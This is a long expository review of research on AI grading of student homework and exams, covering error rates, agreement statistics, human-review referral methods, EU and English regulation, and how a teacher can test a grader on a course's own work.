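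Supervised systems can make very few errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM, about 0.1%. Human tutors in British classrooms checked every draft before students saw it, and the students' immediate learning was similar to that of students with human tutors. The count covers only factual errors, a narrower category than the one used in Munich.

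AI feedback has also been associated with greater success in a real course. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, studied 215 students in an American Python course. When a student's program failed, the software gave a short hint from GPT-4o-mini, an AI-generated test case that the program should fail, or no AI feedback. The odds of eventually solving the problem were about 2.33 times as high with hints as without AI feedback. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, it would raise a success rate of 80%, for example, to about 90%, although Heickal and Lan describe it as more than twice the likelihood.

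The paper calls the result an association because students received feedback only after a failed attempt, although the software assigned the type of feedback at random. Hints made no significant difference to whether the next attempt was better. The outcome was whether students finished the same exercise, which doesn't show that they could solve a new one unaided.

The hints were mostly sound, with GPT-4.1 judging 2% of a sample of 442 to be incorrect. But 24% of the test cases were invalid, because even the reference solution failed them. A student who trusted such a test would be looking for a fault that did not exist. Test cases had no significant association with eventual success, which suggests that the quality of AI feedback matters, though the two kinds of feedback also differed in form. Errors do less harm in programming than in homework on paper, because the course's own fixed tests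 told students after each attempt whether the code worked, and paper homework has no such check.

The best evidence on AI-assisted comments comes from *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Teaching assistants commented on first drafts of the students' writing, with AI suggestions for half the students on the first assignment and for the other half on the second. Revised drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher when the teaching assistants had the suggestions, an effect of half a standard deviation.

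GPT-4o scored those drafts with the same rubric and procedure that had generated the suggestions, which may have favoured students who followed them. Students later took a test, marked by people who did not know who had received which feedback. The average was 59% with AI suggestions and 56% without, not a significant difference. But the analysis adjusted for the quality of the revised draft, so it would have hidden any learning that came from writing a better revision. The assistants did not save any time.

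This trial does not show that unsupervised AI feedback is safe, because students saw only what the assistants had approved, and the assistants overrode 11.3% of the AI's judgements on whether an essay met a criterion. Human comments are also an imperfect standard. An automated check rated 96.0% of the comments as accurate when assistants worked alone, and 97.6% when they had AI suggestions.

### Uses ranked by the harm of an undetected error

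In practice work, the main danger is that a student learns something false, so accepting a wrong answer or giving a wrong explanation is worse than wrongly taking off a point. When a mark decides whether a student can continue, rejecting a correct answer may be the most harmful error, even if the student knows that the grader is wrong. The following order, from least to most harmful, is a judgement based on how long an error's effects are likely to last and how hard they are to reverse.

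1. **Practice exercises that students can test themselves.** With code that runs against reliable tests, a wrong hint usually costs some time and little else.
2. **Comments on a draft that a person will mark later.** A bad suggestion can make the revision worse, but the later marker has a chance to notice it and explain.
3. **Practice exercises with no other check.** No points are at stake, but a student may carry a false belief into later topics and the examination. If the grader makes the same error for everyone, the whole class may learn it.
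4. **Homework that carries a little credit.** The student can pick up the same false belief and also lose a few points. One such loss hardly matters, but a grader that repeatedly rejects a student's usual method could lower the final grade.
5. **Coursework and examinations that make up much of a grade.** A single error can now change the grade, and students may have no later work with which to make up for it.
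6. **Marks that decide progression or admission.** Near the pass mark, one point can cost a student a year or a place. A false acceptance can do harm here too, by sending a student into a course that depends on something the student has not learned.

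## What agreement with human markers shows

A model's mark can match the mark it gave the same work earlier, another model's mark, a person's mark, or the mark the work deserves. These are separate properties, and a good result on one is weak evidence of the next.

| Property | How it can hold without the next one |
|---|---|
| Repeatability: the grader gives the same mark again | One model gives the solution 4 every time, and another gives it 7 every time |
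| Agreement between models | Both models give 4 because the student skipped a step, but the teacher allows that and gives 10 |
| Agreement with a person | The teacher and the model both give 4 because the reference solution contains a typing error |
| Correctness: the mark follows from the facts and the rubric | – |

### Repeating a mark does not correct it

A model's marks can agree more closely with each other than with human marks. Schaus and Ronval had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark all 435 of their geometry scripts four times. Two runs differed by 0.58 points out of 40 on average, while each run differed from the human marks by about 1.9. Averaging the four runs barely reduced the error, which was 1.87 points compared with 1.88 to 2.01 for single runs.

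*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) found a wider gap. The study used 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning on Khan Academy, an online learning platform. Three people judged each yes-or-no criterion, and the majority verdict became the reference. The table gives kappas for models at their lowest reasoning setting.

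| Model | Agreement with itself over seven runs | Agreement of one run with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The two most repeatable models agreed slightly less with people than the other two, although the differences are too small to rank the models. Taking the majority verdict of seven runs raised agreement with people by only about 0.01. Voting removes random errors, but these models mostly made the same errors from run to run. If a model wrongly rejects a valid method in nine runs out of ten, a majority of seven runs will reject it more than 99% of the time.

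Repeatability results also apply only to the model version tested. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that upgrading a model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. It also found two models that correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

### When most solutions are correct

In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, as noted earlier, a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with the expert about 72% of the time, without finding a single error. Kappa exposes this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

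kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expert accepts 72% of solutions and this grader accepts 100%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0, or 0.72. The observed agreement is also 0.72, so kappa is zero. The table compares this grader with a hypothetical stricter one on 100 solutions.

| | Accepts everything | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
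| Correct solutions accepted, out of 72 | 72 | 48 |
| Faulty solutions caught, out of 28 | 0 | 24 |
| Agreement with the expert | 72% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The stricter grader has a much higher kappa, but it marks a third of correct solutions wrong. A teacher would need the first two rows of the table to choose between the graders.

The last row is another chance-corrected measure, and it ranks the graders in the opposite order. Its estimate of chance agreement is low when most verdicts are the same, so a grader that never finds an error gets a respectable score. The choice of measure can matter this much with real marks too. For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) had groups of four people grade the same Java programs. Average agreement on correctness was 0.22 by Krippendorff's alpha,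 which like kappa corrects for chance, and 0.63 by AC2.

The share of correct work also explains why, in the circuit benchmark by Chen and colleagues, lenient Llama 3 70B beat stricter GPT-4o on completeness and method but lost badly on units. The order can reverse even if each grader behaves the same way on every criterion. In an invented example, a lenient grader passes 99% of correct work and catches 40% of faults, while a strict one passes 95% and catches 90%. If 95 students in 100 have used a correct method, the lenient grader marks about 96% of students correctly and the strict one about 95%. If only 60 have handled their units properly, the lenient grader marks about 75% correctly and the strict one about 93%. At these rates, the lenient grader is more accurate whenever more than about 93% of students are right.

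### What a percentage counts

If a grader judges each criterion correctly 92% of the time and its errors are independent, a report covering five criteria has a 66% chance (0.92⁵) of being entirely correct. A student who receives ten such reports in a term has less than a 2% chance that all ten are free of errors.

Errors are seldom fully independent. As in the circuit benchmark, the share of fully correct reports depends on how much errors cluster, and here it could be anywhere from 60% to 92%. In the geometry scripts, two runs of Gemini agreed on each of the 28 criteria an average of 98.4% of the time. If disagreements were independent, about 63% of scripts would get identical verdicts on all 28. The total marks were identical for 67.5%, though two differences can also cancel out in a total. Only 49% of students got the same total in all four runs, but 94.7% got the same pass or fail result.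 How repeatable the grading appears therefore depends on whether one compares criteria, totals or pass or fail results.

### Eighteen models and their teachers

Agreement between models can look like independent confirmation. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) examined this agreement using 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course for cognitive science students. Eighteen models gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 point. They had no reference solution, and the prompt told them to work out their own before grading.

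The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here also falls when one marker is consistently stricter than another. The models' agreement with the teachers ranged from 0.204 to 0.470. Their agreement with the consensus, meaning the most common mark among the 18 models, ranged from 0.599 to 0.892. GPT-4.1 mini was closest to the consensus, but its agreement with the teachers was only 0.392. Claude Haiku 3.5 was closest to the teachers and second furthest from the consensus.

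Much of the gap comes from the models marking more strictly than the teachers. The teachers gave 0.726 points on average and full marks to 63% of answers, while no model averaged more than 0.608 or gave full marks to more than 43%. Across the 18 models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.89 between a model's average mark and its agreement with the teachers. Claude Haiku 3.5 may therefore have come first more because it was lenient than because it was good at finding faults in code.

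The 18 votes behind the consensus were also not fully independent. Eight of the models came from OpenAI and five from Google, and each model was measured against a consensus that included its own vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same company. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so choosing better models may not make the votes more independent.

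Jukiewicz considers that the teachers may have been tired or lenient, or that the models may have made the same mistakes. The marks alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Running the students' programs on test inputs could have settled many of the disagreements, but not how many marks an almost correct program deserves.

### The "strict grader" instruction

A sentence in the prompt can also affect how closely a model agrees with human markers. Habibullah and colleagues tested this on the computer vision examination discussed earlier, which two people had marked independently. The usual prompt described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The alternative described it as "HARSH", required the lowest defensible score for incomplete or buggy work, and added the rule "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

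With the harsh version, 14 of the 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 points out of 35, about three times the gap between the two human graders. Three models gave almost everyone zero. Larger models were not reliably less prone to these errors.

The rule against partial credit, which contradicts a rubric that awards it, was enough by itself to make two of three models stop grading. The tone was not the cause, since replacing "HARSH" with "FAIR" and keeping the two rules made little difference. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero came with an explanation listing the partial credit they had earned.

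The leading closed models became harsher but kept grading. GPT-5.5's error, for example, rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points.

On a machine learning exam taken by 1,038 students, the same instruction made ten of the open-weight models worse and seven better. Most models had been too generous on this exam, so grading more harshly brought some of them closer to the human marks. A teacher who tried the instruction only on this exam might have concluded that it improved grading.

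Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, largely fixed the problem. The researchers trained five small open models on about 3,900 answers from the two examinations to predict the average of the two human marks, then tested them on students whose work was not in the training data. The average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 points on the vision examination and from 7.95 to 3.41, out of about 65, on the machine learning examination. After fine-tuning, harsh instructions raised the error by at most 0.32 points. Training on only one examination also improved grading on the other in nine of the ten cases, but less than training on both did.

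Comparing these errors with the gap between two human graders makes the models look better than they are. The two graders differed by 2.61 points on the vision examination, but the models' errors are measured from the average of the two marks, which is less noisy than either mark alone. A model whose errors were independent and as large as one person's would have an expected error of about √(1.5/2) of the human gap, or 2.26 points. GPT-5.5 with a lenient prompt had an error of 2.25. The researchers' fairer test, which compares the model with each grader separately, found it level with a human grader but no better.

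In nine of ten comparisons, the fine-tuned models did better than a human grader on that fairer test. Habibullah and colleagues describe this as "more reliable, not more correct". A model trained on two people's marks can average out their random errors, but it will also learn any mistake they both make.

### When the teacher is wrong

Human marks are sometimes wrong, and in all these comparisons a grader that gives the correct mark is then counted as being in error. When Schaus and Ronval looked at the largest disagreements in the entrance examination, they found blank answers with full marks, because an examiner had clicked "100% correct answer" instead of the neighbouring "question not answered". Students had generally spotted the slips that cost them points when they reviewed their scripts, but nobody had reported the ones in their favour. The remaining errors therefore make an accurate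 grader look too harsh.

Graders also disagree with themselves. In the Java study, Messer and colleagues secretly included one program twice. Of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same grades for all four qualities both times. The correctness grade changed by an average of 1.8 steps on a 14-step scale, yet 24 of the 28 graders said they had been consistent. Many of the graders had little or no marking experience. The assignment was also open-ended, so homework with a definite answer should produce less inconsistency.

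A second marker who sees neither the first person's marks nor the model's can catch slips and show how closely people agree. Which work is re-marked matters as much as whether the second marker is independent. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) marked computer graphics exams before seeing any marks from Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed every item where the two differed by half a mark or more. Across 20 exam papers, this review changed 11 of the human marks and 7 of the model's.

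Among the marks that changed, the human marks were wrong at least as often as the model's. But only disagreements were rechecked, so any error that both made remains undiscovered. At least eight of the changes raised a human mark to match the model's, and the published agreement figures use the revised marks. The average gap between human and model marks was 0.85 out of 20 on those 20 papers, compared with 1.45 on 15 other papers where AlGhamdi changed nothing. Differences between the two sets of papers may explain some of that.

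Even an independent second marker can't detect an error that both markers take from the same reference solution, but models might help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a multiple-choice question on which all 37 models tested chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and attributes such agreement to a flaw in the test. If several models contradict the reference in the same way, that is a good reason to rework the problem, but not to change the mark without reworking it.

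Markers sometimes disagree because the marking rules don't cover an answer, and in those cases neither marker is wrong. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three models marked 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. The average kappa between pairs was 0.47 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models. Most of this difference came from three answers that the marking rules didn't cover. Without them, the two groups' agreement was almost the same, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The models' higher agreement on those three answers doesn't show that they marked them correctly, because the rules didn't define a correct mark. A second marker can reveal that the rules are incomplete, but whoever sets the rules has to decide how such answers should be marked.

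## Deciding which marks a person must check

An automatic grader saves hardly any work if a person re-marks everything, but if nobody checks its marks, its errors reach students. Referral is a compromise in which the software accepts the marks that seem likely to be correct and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Coverage is the share of grading decisions the software accepts. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the accepted marks but more work for people.

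How much a person's checking reduces errors depends on how the software identifies doubtful marks. Suppose the software makes 1,000 marking decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. If it refers 200 decisions to a person, including 70 of the wrong ones, the 800 it accepts contain 30 errors, a rate of just under 4%. Referring 200 at random would catch about 20 errors and leave the rate at about 10%. A signal of doubt is therefore useful only if the decisions it flags are wrong more often than the others, and the software has to flag them without knowing the right marks.

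### Disagreement between runs

The simplest signal is how much the mark changes when the model grades the same work again. The 2024 system at ETH Zurich marked each thermodynamics exam ten times. Kortemeyer reports that a filter based on the spread of those marks accepted 212 of the 252 exams (84.1%) but raised *R*² only from 0.459 to 0.491. All ten runs worked from the same transcription, so if it contained a misread number, the ten marks could be close together but wrong.

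*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) tested a more elaborate version, called SURE, on a programming course for psychology students at the University of Amsterdam. The 46 students answered 130 coding and written questions across five assignments. Three small OpenAI models each marked every answer 20 times. The most common mark became the provisional one, and the share of runs that gave it became the certainty. SURE referred an answer to a person if its certainty was below 70%, meaning that fewer than 14 of the 20 runs gave the provisional mark. The researchers chose this threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

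Up to four people had also marked each answer, and their most common mark counted as correct. With SURE, the estimated chance of a correct mark was 78% to 89% for the individual models, compared with 91% to 95% for the human graders. Pooling the three models' marks raised it to 93%, because the models often disagreed on answers that one of them alone would have marked wrongly with high certainty. But the pooled version also referred more answers to a person. It typically saved 26% to 58% of the human marking time on the four test assignments, less than the 40% to 90% given in the paper's abstract.

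The researchers then repeated the test with three larger models, running each one seven times. This time they calculated course grades and checked whether each grade fell within the range that the human graders' marks would have produced.

| Marker | Grades in human range, no referral | Grades in human range, with SURE | Marking time saved with SURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | about 93% |
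| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 39% | about 85% |
| Codestral | 0% | 13% | about 50% |
| All three pooled | 24% | 96% | about 40% |

GPT-5 seldom gave different marks to the same answer, so few of its errors reached a person. The pooled models marked poorly without SURE but did best with it, mainly because people would have done about 60% of the marking.

The test also favors referring answers to a person, whichever ones a system refers. The researchers gave each referred answer a mark that one of the human graders had already assigned, rather than having someone re-mark it. The human graders' marks also defined the correct mark and the acceptable range, so a system that referred every answer would have looked about as good as a human grader. Certainty was informative, since all 20 runs agreed on most correct marks and often disagreed on incorrect ones. But measuring how much it adds would require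 comparing SURE with a system that referred the same number of answers at random.

### Departure from the student's other answers

A second signal comes from the student's marks on the rest of the exam. If a student who has done well elsewhere gets zero for an easy step, either the student slipped or the grader did. Item-response theory, a branch of test statistics, makes this comparison precise. It estimates the probability *p* that a student will get a particular step right:

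*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the step, and *a* is how sharply the step separates stronger students from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, *p* is 0.5. For a student with an ability of 2 and a step with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, *p* is 0.88. The risk of accepting the grader's mark is the difference between *p* and that mark on a scale from 0 to 1. For this student, the risk is 0.12 if the grader gives full credit and 0.88 if it gives none. With a limit of 0.3, the software would accept the first mark and refer the second to a person.

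In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) applied this method to 342 first-year exams that GPT-5 had marked. In one case, a strong student made a sign error at the start of a problem and then calculated correctly from the wrong value. The teaching assistant gave follow-through credit, but GPT-5 did not and awarded 1 point instead of 2. Because the low marks did not fit the student's other work, the filter referred four decisions in a row for a person to check.

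If a student with low marks solves a hard step by an unusual method and the grader wrongly rejects it, the zero matches the formula's prediction, so the software accepts it. The method therefore gives the least protection to students whose correct answers are the most surprising. It can also miss an error that affects the whole class. In ordinary use, the software has no human marks to start from, so it must estimate difficulty from the grader's own marks. If a faulty reference solution makes the grader reject everyone's answer, the step will appear to be very hard.

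### The model's own flags

The 2026 system at ETH Zurich marked each exam once and asked GPT-6 Astra to recommend which parts a person should review. The model's reasons included illegible writing, conflicting final answers, missing pages and unclear points in the rubric. If even one criterion was doubtful, the whole part of the question was referred for review.

This left 62.8% of the grading judgments accepted and raised *R*² from 0.937 to 0.980. The problem with the hand-drawn diagram of the aircraft engine had the lowest share accepted, 45.7%, and the largest rise in *R*², from 0.858 to 0.973, so the flagged work does seem to have been harder to mark.

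The model can flag only the difficulties it detects, so it is unlikely to flag an answer when it confidently reads a 7 as a 1 or doesn't recognise a valid method. Kortemeyer also describes the model's criteria for flagging as opaque. A teacher can make the other two filters stricter by changing a number, but these flags offer only one level of coverage.

### Comparing the results

The table shows each filter's results in the ETH Zurich exams. The 2025 system used the item-response method. "Credit only" means the filter also referred every step to which the grader gave no credit or almost none.

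| Exam and system | Signal | Coverage | *R*² without filter | *R*² with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics, 2024 | Spread over ten runs | 84.1% | 0.459 | 0.491 |
| Thermodynamics, 2025 | Item response | 80% | 0.43–0.48 | 0.724 |
| | Item response, credit only | 50% | | 0.908 |
| | Item response, credit only, stricter | 21% | | 0.959 |
| Thermodynamics, 2026 | Model's own flags | 62.8% | 0.937 | 0.980 |
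| Calculus, GPT-5 | Item response | 81% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| | Item response, credit only, stricter | about 30% | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The better model made more difference than any filter. The 2026 system had a higher *R*² without referring any judgments than the 2025 system had after referring half.

The filtered figures are also less comparable than they look, because each filter accepts different amounts of work from different students. A student with more accepted parts has more chances to earn points from both the software and the assistants, and this alone can raise *R*². In an extreme example from Kortemeyer, a filter accepts only full credit, and the assistants agree with exactly half of the accepted points in every exam. *R*² would then be 1 although half of the points would be wrong, but the problem would be visible in the slope of the fitted line.

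The slope for the strictest calculus filter was 1.03, which rules out anything that bad. But the published line implies that GPT-5 gave each student about half a point more than the assistants did, on roughly five accepted points. Almost all the remaining errors must be points the assistants would not have given, because a person would see the steps that GPT-5 marked wrong. The filter therefore protects students from losing points unfairly, but it would leave some believing that a mistake was correct.

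Kortemeyer and colleagues describe the accuracy at this setting as "human-level", but the setting leaves about 70% of the decisions to people. The study had only one set of human marks, so GPT-5 could not be compared with a second human marker.

Coverage also doesn't measure time saved, because a person who has to judge one part of a question may need to read the rest of the page, and checking a diagram can take longer than checking a number. Referral rates depend on how a system checks for errors. The regrading step in the circuit homework study referred very few solutions, but it checked only those that had lost points.

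### Does a person in the loop make a grader safe?

A person can correct an error only if it reaches them and they notice it. In the example at the start of this section, the software referred 70 of its 100 errors. If reviewers corrected 80% of those, they would fix 56, and 44 would still reach students.

One way to close the first gap is to have a person check every mark. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Students in two mathematics courses took six short handwritten tests, worth at most one extra point in total on a final grade out of 20. GPT-5.1 marked an image of each answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed marking key. The highest of the five became the provisional mark, so that a chance low mark would not hurt the student. A person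 then saw the answer, all five marks and the model's reasoning, and accepted or changed the provisional mark.

The researchers had hoped to use the spread of the five marks to find errors, but they found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real mistakes, so a person checks everything. This is compatible with the Amsterdam result, because a signal can be good enough to reduce the number of errors, as it was there, without being good enough to make checking the other marks unnecessary.

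Having a person check every mark limits the time saved. In a timed comparison, six experienced graders took 23.3% less time with the model's marks and reasoning than without them (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 40.5%). The introduction of the paper reporting this comparison gives a lower figure of about 16%.

It is harder to tell whether the graders were really checking. When they could see the model's mark, their own was usually close to it, but a few large disagreements kept the average gap about the same as in manual grading. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, and regard it as a stabilising influence. Anchoring would make marks more consistent, but it would make them more accurate only if the model's mark was better than the one the grader would have chosen alone. Because the model's provisional mark was the highest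 of five, anchoring would also tend to make the marking more generous.

The graders did not simply defer to the model. On one question, both applied a requirement that was missing from the marking key, and one grader's agreement with the model fell to a kappa of 0.50. Tutors in the numerics course discussed earlier also corrected many of the AI grader's reports. But corrections show only the errors that reviewers caught. The earlier experiment with teachers is more direct evidence of what reviewers miss. Those teachers more readily accepted a wrongly harsh score if they thought it came from AI.

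A human check probably removes many errors, especially obvious ones, but nobody has established what share. It is also weaker than an independent second opinion, because a reviewer who approves the model's mark of 6 might have given the work an 8 without seeing that mark. Reviewers could avoid this by marking the work before looking at the model's mark, but they would lose most of the time saved.

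### What the rules require

In England, the exams regulator Ofqual said in 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Its rules apply to regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A-levels, so they don't cover ordinary homework that a teacher sets and marks. Selective referral might not satisfy such a rule. Even if a person helps to mark every exam, AI is arguably still the sole marker of the answers that aren't referred to a person.

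The EU AI Act's high-risk rules require human oversight of software that evaluates learning outcomes. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

Whether homework-grading software falls in the high-risk category depends mainly on how its results are used. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes, as an example of the category, software that grades assignments "which count towards a final evaluation". Weekly homework worth a few per cent of a course would seem to qualify. The example also covers software that only proposes grades, so the software probably stays in the category even if a teacher approves each mark. A tool that mainly gives feedback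 is also included if the teacher later uses its reports to decide on grades.

The Commission's examples of tools outside the high-risk category include a pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses. None of the examples covers practice homework that a teacher sets and software marks, but by analogy it is probably also outside the high-risk rules as long as the results never influence a grade. Another exemption, for software that looks for inconsistencies in marks teachers have already given, could cover a model used only as a second check.

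These distinctions are not final. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, warns that its examples are not exhaustive. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national regulators to follow the guidelines. The Amsterdam researchers argue that SURE meets the Act's requirement for human oversight because people handle the uncertain cases. A regulator might accept that, or might ask who oversees the wrong marks that the software rated as certain.

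## Designing an evaluation for a course

Published error rates come from particular courses, with their own problems, rubrics and students, so a teacher who wants to rely on a grader should test it on work from the course that will use it. A full test would be excessive for a few optional exercises, but it's easier to justify for a course that repeats its homework every year.

### Choosing the solutions

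The test should use real submissions from earlier years, because students make different mistakes from those a teacher or a language model would invent. A random sample shows how often the grader would be wrong in ordinary use, but it contains few of the hardest cases. For example, about 28% of the circuit solutions in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* contained a mistake, so a random sample of 100 would include only about 28 that the grader could wrongly accept, and fewer with any one type of mistake.

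The teacher should therefore add more solutions with typical errors and with valid but unusual methods. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, allows such oversampling if the analysis corrects for it. Suppose half of the test solutions are faulty, and the grader misjudges 10% of the faulty solutions and 2% of the correct ones. Its error rate in the test is 6%, but in a course where 28% of solutions are faulty, it would be about 4.2% (0.28 × 10% + 0.72 × 2%).

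If no earlier student used a particular valid method, the teacher can write a solution that uses it. Altered copies of real solutions are also useful, because the teacher knows in advance what mark they deserve. Nagl proposes such tests for law examinations, and they are easy to adapt to homework. In the earlier problem about power in a resistor, the teacher could change the current from 2 to 3 amperes and recalculate everything after it. The mark should fall by exactly the amount the rubric specifies. If the teacher then adds a new mistake to a later step, the grader should find that too. Removing a necessary step should lower the mark, and adding irrelevant lines should not raise it.

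Blank and nearly blank answers also belong in the test. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5-72B rejected more than 90% of meaningless or irrelevant answers. But when the whole answer was the word "solution", the model sometimes reconstructed a correct explanation from the reference and credited the student with it.

### Setting the human reference marks

Two people who know the course should mark every solution independently and without seeing the grader's output, because anchoring would otherwise make the agreement look better than it is. They should keep their original marks, which show how closely people agree on each criterion, and then discuss where they differ. They can settle many of the differences by reworking the problem.

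Where markers still differ because the rubric allows more than one mark, they should record both marks as acceptable. Forcing a single mark can lead to choosing the wrong model, and Nagl cites research in which models selected that way performed up to 31% worse.

A third person, such as the teaching assistant who normally does the marking, should mark the same solutions under ordinary working conditions to provide a human baseline. Using one of the first two markers would bias the comparison against the model, because that person helped to decide the reference marks. Nagl found a related problem in several legal studies, which compared the model with the average or majority of the human markers but compared the humans only with one another.

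In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, for example, GPT-5.1's best point agreement of about 74% is hard to interpret without the graduate assistant's 81%.

### Keeping tuning separate from testing

Most teachers will adjust the prompt and rubric after seeing the grader's first mistakes. They then need to run the final test on different student solutions, because a prompt can work better on the examples used to revise it than on others. The calculus project at Irvine did not fully separate the work used for refinement from the work used for testing. Yu and colleagues refined their system mainly on the spring 2025 quizzes, and their published accuracy figures come from the same term. They also ran the system on six new quizzes that autumn, which could have provided a cleaner test, but the paper's figures don't include them.

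*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* studied reading errors in the work of 11 students and tested its regrading step on the work of 18 others, but both groups had solved the same 62 problems. This is a good test for a course that sets the same problems every year, but it doesn't show how the grader would handle a new problem with a new reference solution and rubric. Nagl recommends dividing the material by task if the claim is about future examinations.

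A teacher can use different students and different problems for tuning and testing. With 40 students and 20 problems, there are 800 solutions. The teacher could tune the prompt on 20 students' answers to 10 of the problems, then test it on the other 20 students' answers to the other 10. That leaves 200 solutions for tuning and 200 for testing. The remaining 400 can help explain a poor result by showing whether the grader has more trouble with new students or new problems.

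If a teacher changes the prompt because of an error in the final test, the solutions in that test have now been used for tuning, and the next test needs new ones. For the same reason, McCaffrey and colleagues reserve the evaluation sample for the developers' final choice of scoring model.

### What to measure

A single accuracy figure would hide most of what a teacher needs to know, so the test should report several results separately.

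| What to test | What to count |
|---|---|
| False acceptances, by criterion | Faulty work that passes, as a share of all faulty work |
| False rejections, by criterion | Correct work that fails, as a share of all correct work |
| Feedback | Reports with a false statement, and reports that miss the student's first real mistake |
| Repeatability | Solutions whose verdict changes when the grader marks them again |
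| Wrong reference solutions | Correct answers that lose marks, and whether anything warns the teacher |
| Handwriting and language | Changes in the mark when only the handwriting or phrasing changes |

To check the feedback, someone has to read each report beside the student's work. They should ask whether the advice would mislead a student who followed it. This standard is stricter than the one Chen and colleagues applied to GPT-4o's revised feedback.

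Grading the same hundred solutions five times would be a reasonable start for measuring repeatability. The resulting 500 grades are not independent tests, because the solutions are the same each time. Nagl suggests also varying the rubric and the model on a sample, to find out which causes most of the variation.

The Durham experiment showed how much damage a false reference can do, so the teacher should include a few deliberately wrong references in the test. No grader can be expected to mark well from these, so the teacher should check whether the system detects that the reference contradicts its own solution or many of the students' answers, and reports the problem to the teacher before any marks go out.

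Wording inside a submission can also sway a grader, so the evaluation should test for that too.

### How many solutions are enough

Chen and colleagues counted 85 of 87 reports (97.7%) as correct after they improved GPT-4o's prompts. Another 87 solutions would probably have given a different figure. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies.

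The simplest formula gives an interval from 94.6% to 100.9%, which is impossible at the top. The Wilson interval works better near 100%. If *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 85/87 and *n* = 87, this gives about 92.0% to 99.4%, so the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8%.

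In a class of 200 students with ten problems each, the grader writes 2,000 reports. An error rate of 2.3% would mean about 46 wrong reports, and 8% would mean 160. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any advantage from having written the hints for the same collection of homework.

A teacher needs about 300 independent cases without an error to show that a grader's true error rate is below 1%. If the rate is 1%, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 299 cases. The requirement rises to about 475 cases if the grader makes one error and about 630 if it makes two.

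The error must be possible in all 300 cases. For example, to show that the grader accepts less than 1% of faulty work, the teacher needs 300 faulty solutions. A random sample from the circuit course would need more than 1,000 solutions to include that many.

### Why ten solutions by one student are not ten tests

A student's solutions tend to share handwriting, notation and misunderstandings. If the grader reads one student's 7s as 1s, it may misgrade several of that student's solutions but have no trouble with another student's neat work. Ten more solutions from the same student therefore provide less information than ten from different students.

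A common approximation for the effective number of cases is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of solutions, *m* is the number per student, and *r* is the correlation between errors on one student's work. For 300 solutions from 30 students and an assumed correlation of 0.2, this gives 300/2.8, or about 107. If the model made no grading errors in such a test, the result would show only that its error rate is below about 3%.

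Errors also cluster by problem, as they did in the Munich statistics examination, and this may matter more. A test with 300 students but only ten problems would reveal little about faults confined to a single problem. If the grader fails badly on one problem in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen problems will include none of those it grades badly.

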